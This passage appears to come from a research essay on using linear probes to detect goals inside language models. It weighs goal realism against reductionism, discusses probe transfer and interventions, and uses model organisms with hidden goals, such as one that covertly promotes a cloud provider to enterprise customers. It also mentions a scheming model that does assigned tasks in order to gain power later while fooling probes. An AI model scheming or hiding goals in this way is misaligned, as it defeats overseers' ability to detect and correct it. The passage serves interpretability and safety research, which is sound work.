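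Researchers may be able to get around the lack of contrast by probing for how a model evaluates its options. A model that chooses between options may represent how good each one is, and this varies even if the goal never does. Researchers could then infer the goal from the options that score highly. In a neuroscience study by El-Gaby and colleagues, mice learned to represent their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Arghal and colleagues decoded a similar quantity, the distance to the goal, which changes with every step while the goal stays where it is.

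### Many goals and no single opposite

A statement is either true or false, and adding "not" turns one into the other, so a truth probe can be trained on statements and their negations together. A goal such as promoting Bird Labs, the invented cloud provider, has no single opposite. The comparison model could promote a rival, warn customers against Bird Labs, or have no preference.

The choice of comparison also determines how the probe scores goals absent from its training. Suppose three goals have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). A probe trained to distinguish the first two has the direction (1, −1) and scores the three goals 1, −1 and 2. It would therefore classify the third goal as the first, with higher confidence than when it classifies the first goal itself.

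Probing for evaluations would restore some of truth's structure, because a model could treat any outcome as wanted or unwanted. Even so, a preference isn't as simple as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement includes the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value V of learning that a statement s is true obeys a different rule, if zero stands for no news:

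P(s) V(s) + P(not s) V(not s) = 0

If values are measured so that their probability-weighted average is zero, and a sale is 90% likely, then a value of −9 for losing the sale implies a value of only 1 for making it. A model that represented values this way would produce a weak signal for making the sale and a strong one for losing it. A probe would have to separate the model's goal from its probability estimates.

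A goal can also be a means to another goal. At work, Bob and Fred both aim to get the animals into their cages, so a probe for their current aim would give the same reading for both. A schemer that works on an assigned task in order to gain power later would likewise represent the task as its current aim. A probe could correctly show that the model is pursuing the user's task but falsely reassure us about why. The linear probes of Kobayashi and colleagues were also trained to identify only an agent's current subgoal, not the whole sequence of subgoals. In one experiment, the probes did so with about 50% accuracy from the middle of the network.

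Changing whether a task serves a goal could distinguish a probe for final goals from a probe for current aims. If the farm stopped paying, Bob would leave and Fred would stay. A probe for final goals should not change its reading for either of them, while a probe for current aims should change its reading for Bob. Researchers could run an equivalent test on model organisms by removing the connection between an assigned task and the goal it serves.

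Finally, a goal may be active only in some contexts, as with the organism that promotes Bird Labs only to enterprise customers. Context affects truth probes too, but a researcher can test a statement just by showing it to the model. A goal that switches on and off lets researchers compare active and inactive cases within one model, but the probe may learn to detect the context, such as the words "enterprise customer", instead of the goal.

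### What transfer shows about goal realism

A goal probe could work on many unfamiliar tasks without having found the distinct internal goal that a goal realist thinks guides the model. In an analogy from Levinstein and Herrmann, someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his views, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. A probe can likewise extract an accurate prediction that plays no part in the model's decisions.

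Linear probes can also transfer equally well in networks with quite different internal arrangements. In simulations by Kutluozen and colleagues, probes did equally well on two trained networks, including on a new kind of data, although the probed coordinates explained 99% of the variation in one network's activations and only 78% in the other's.

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: it has to carry information about something, the system has to use it, and it has to be capable of being wrong. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* similarly counts information and a connection to action among the features of a belief. The third condition needs adapting for goals, because a goal isn't true or false. A natural substitute is that the system can fail to reach its goal. If a researcher blocks the mouse's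 route to the cheese, a probe that reads the goal should still indicate cheese. If the probe's reading changes to wherever the mouse ends up, the probe is predicting the outcome.

Testing whether a model uses its representation of a goal requires an intervention that changes the goal rather than a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to stay dry in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the belief. But weakening the aim of staying dry could also stop the model from choosing the umbrella. A researcher could check which one changed by asking the model what a friend who wants to stay dry should take. Its advice should change if the intervention altered the belief, but not if it altered only the model's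 own aim.

The strongest support for realism would come from a test of Carlsmith's goal slot. Researchers would replace the value along the probe direction with one that occurs naturally in a model with another goal. If the model then pursued the new goal in many unrelated tasks and kept its knowledge and skills, a distinct internal goal would be a good explanation. That explanation would be even better supported if the model pursued the new goal by means that its training had never rewarded for that goal.

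Poor transfer is just as ambiguous. Truth probes often failed to transfer because their training data was narrow, and some recovered after joint training. Herrmann and Levinstein also treat uniformity as partly a practical matter of which methods are available. They count a direction that reverses between subjects as a different way of decoding truth, but suggest that beliefs in different layers could still be uniform if we had a theory of where to look. A goal with a single role in a model's decisions could likewise take several forms in its activations.

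The failure would support reductionism only if it persisted when probes were trained on varied tasks and read many layers and tokens, and if non-linear probes failed too. Interventions that change the apparent goal in one task should also leave it unchanged in others. The most direct evidence would be a set of separate heuristics that predicts the model's behaviour in new situations better than any single goal does.

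A reductionist could accept quite a lot of success from goal probes without giving up the view.

| Result | Possible reductionist explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe transfers to many tasks | Heuristics that developed together share a feature |
| Steering along the probe direction changes behaviour in many tasks | The direction activates several heuristics at once |
| Swapping a value redirects planning towards a new goal, by means that training never rewarded | The goal is a mechanism, and it is real in the way that heat is |

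Accepting the explanation in the last row means giving up the claim that talk of goals only summarises behaviour, at least for that model. A reductionist can still hold that goals consist of something more basic, but a realist can accept that too. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) takes a similar position on belief. It applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements to language models and finds strong accuracy in large ones, reliable effects from steering, moderate coherence, and consistent directions after training on diverse data. It takes these results to support the view that a model has beliefs if its internal states play the right role. If the same standard applies to goals, a model could have a goal to some degree, and more so in some tasks than in others.

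Rajcic and Søgaard could object even to the swapping result. They argue that several interpretations of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts its behaviour well, and that a measurement shows how well the system fits a chosen model of it. They also argue that a goal can depend on the world outside the agent. A mouse searching for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow. A probe could then read "yellow" correctly, and researchers could redirect the mouse by changing the colour. This would show that the mouse has an internal target, but it wouldn't settle whether its goal should be called "cheese" or "something yellow".
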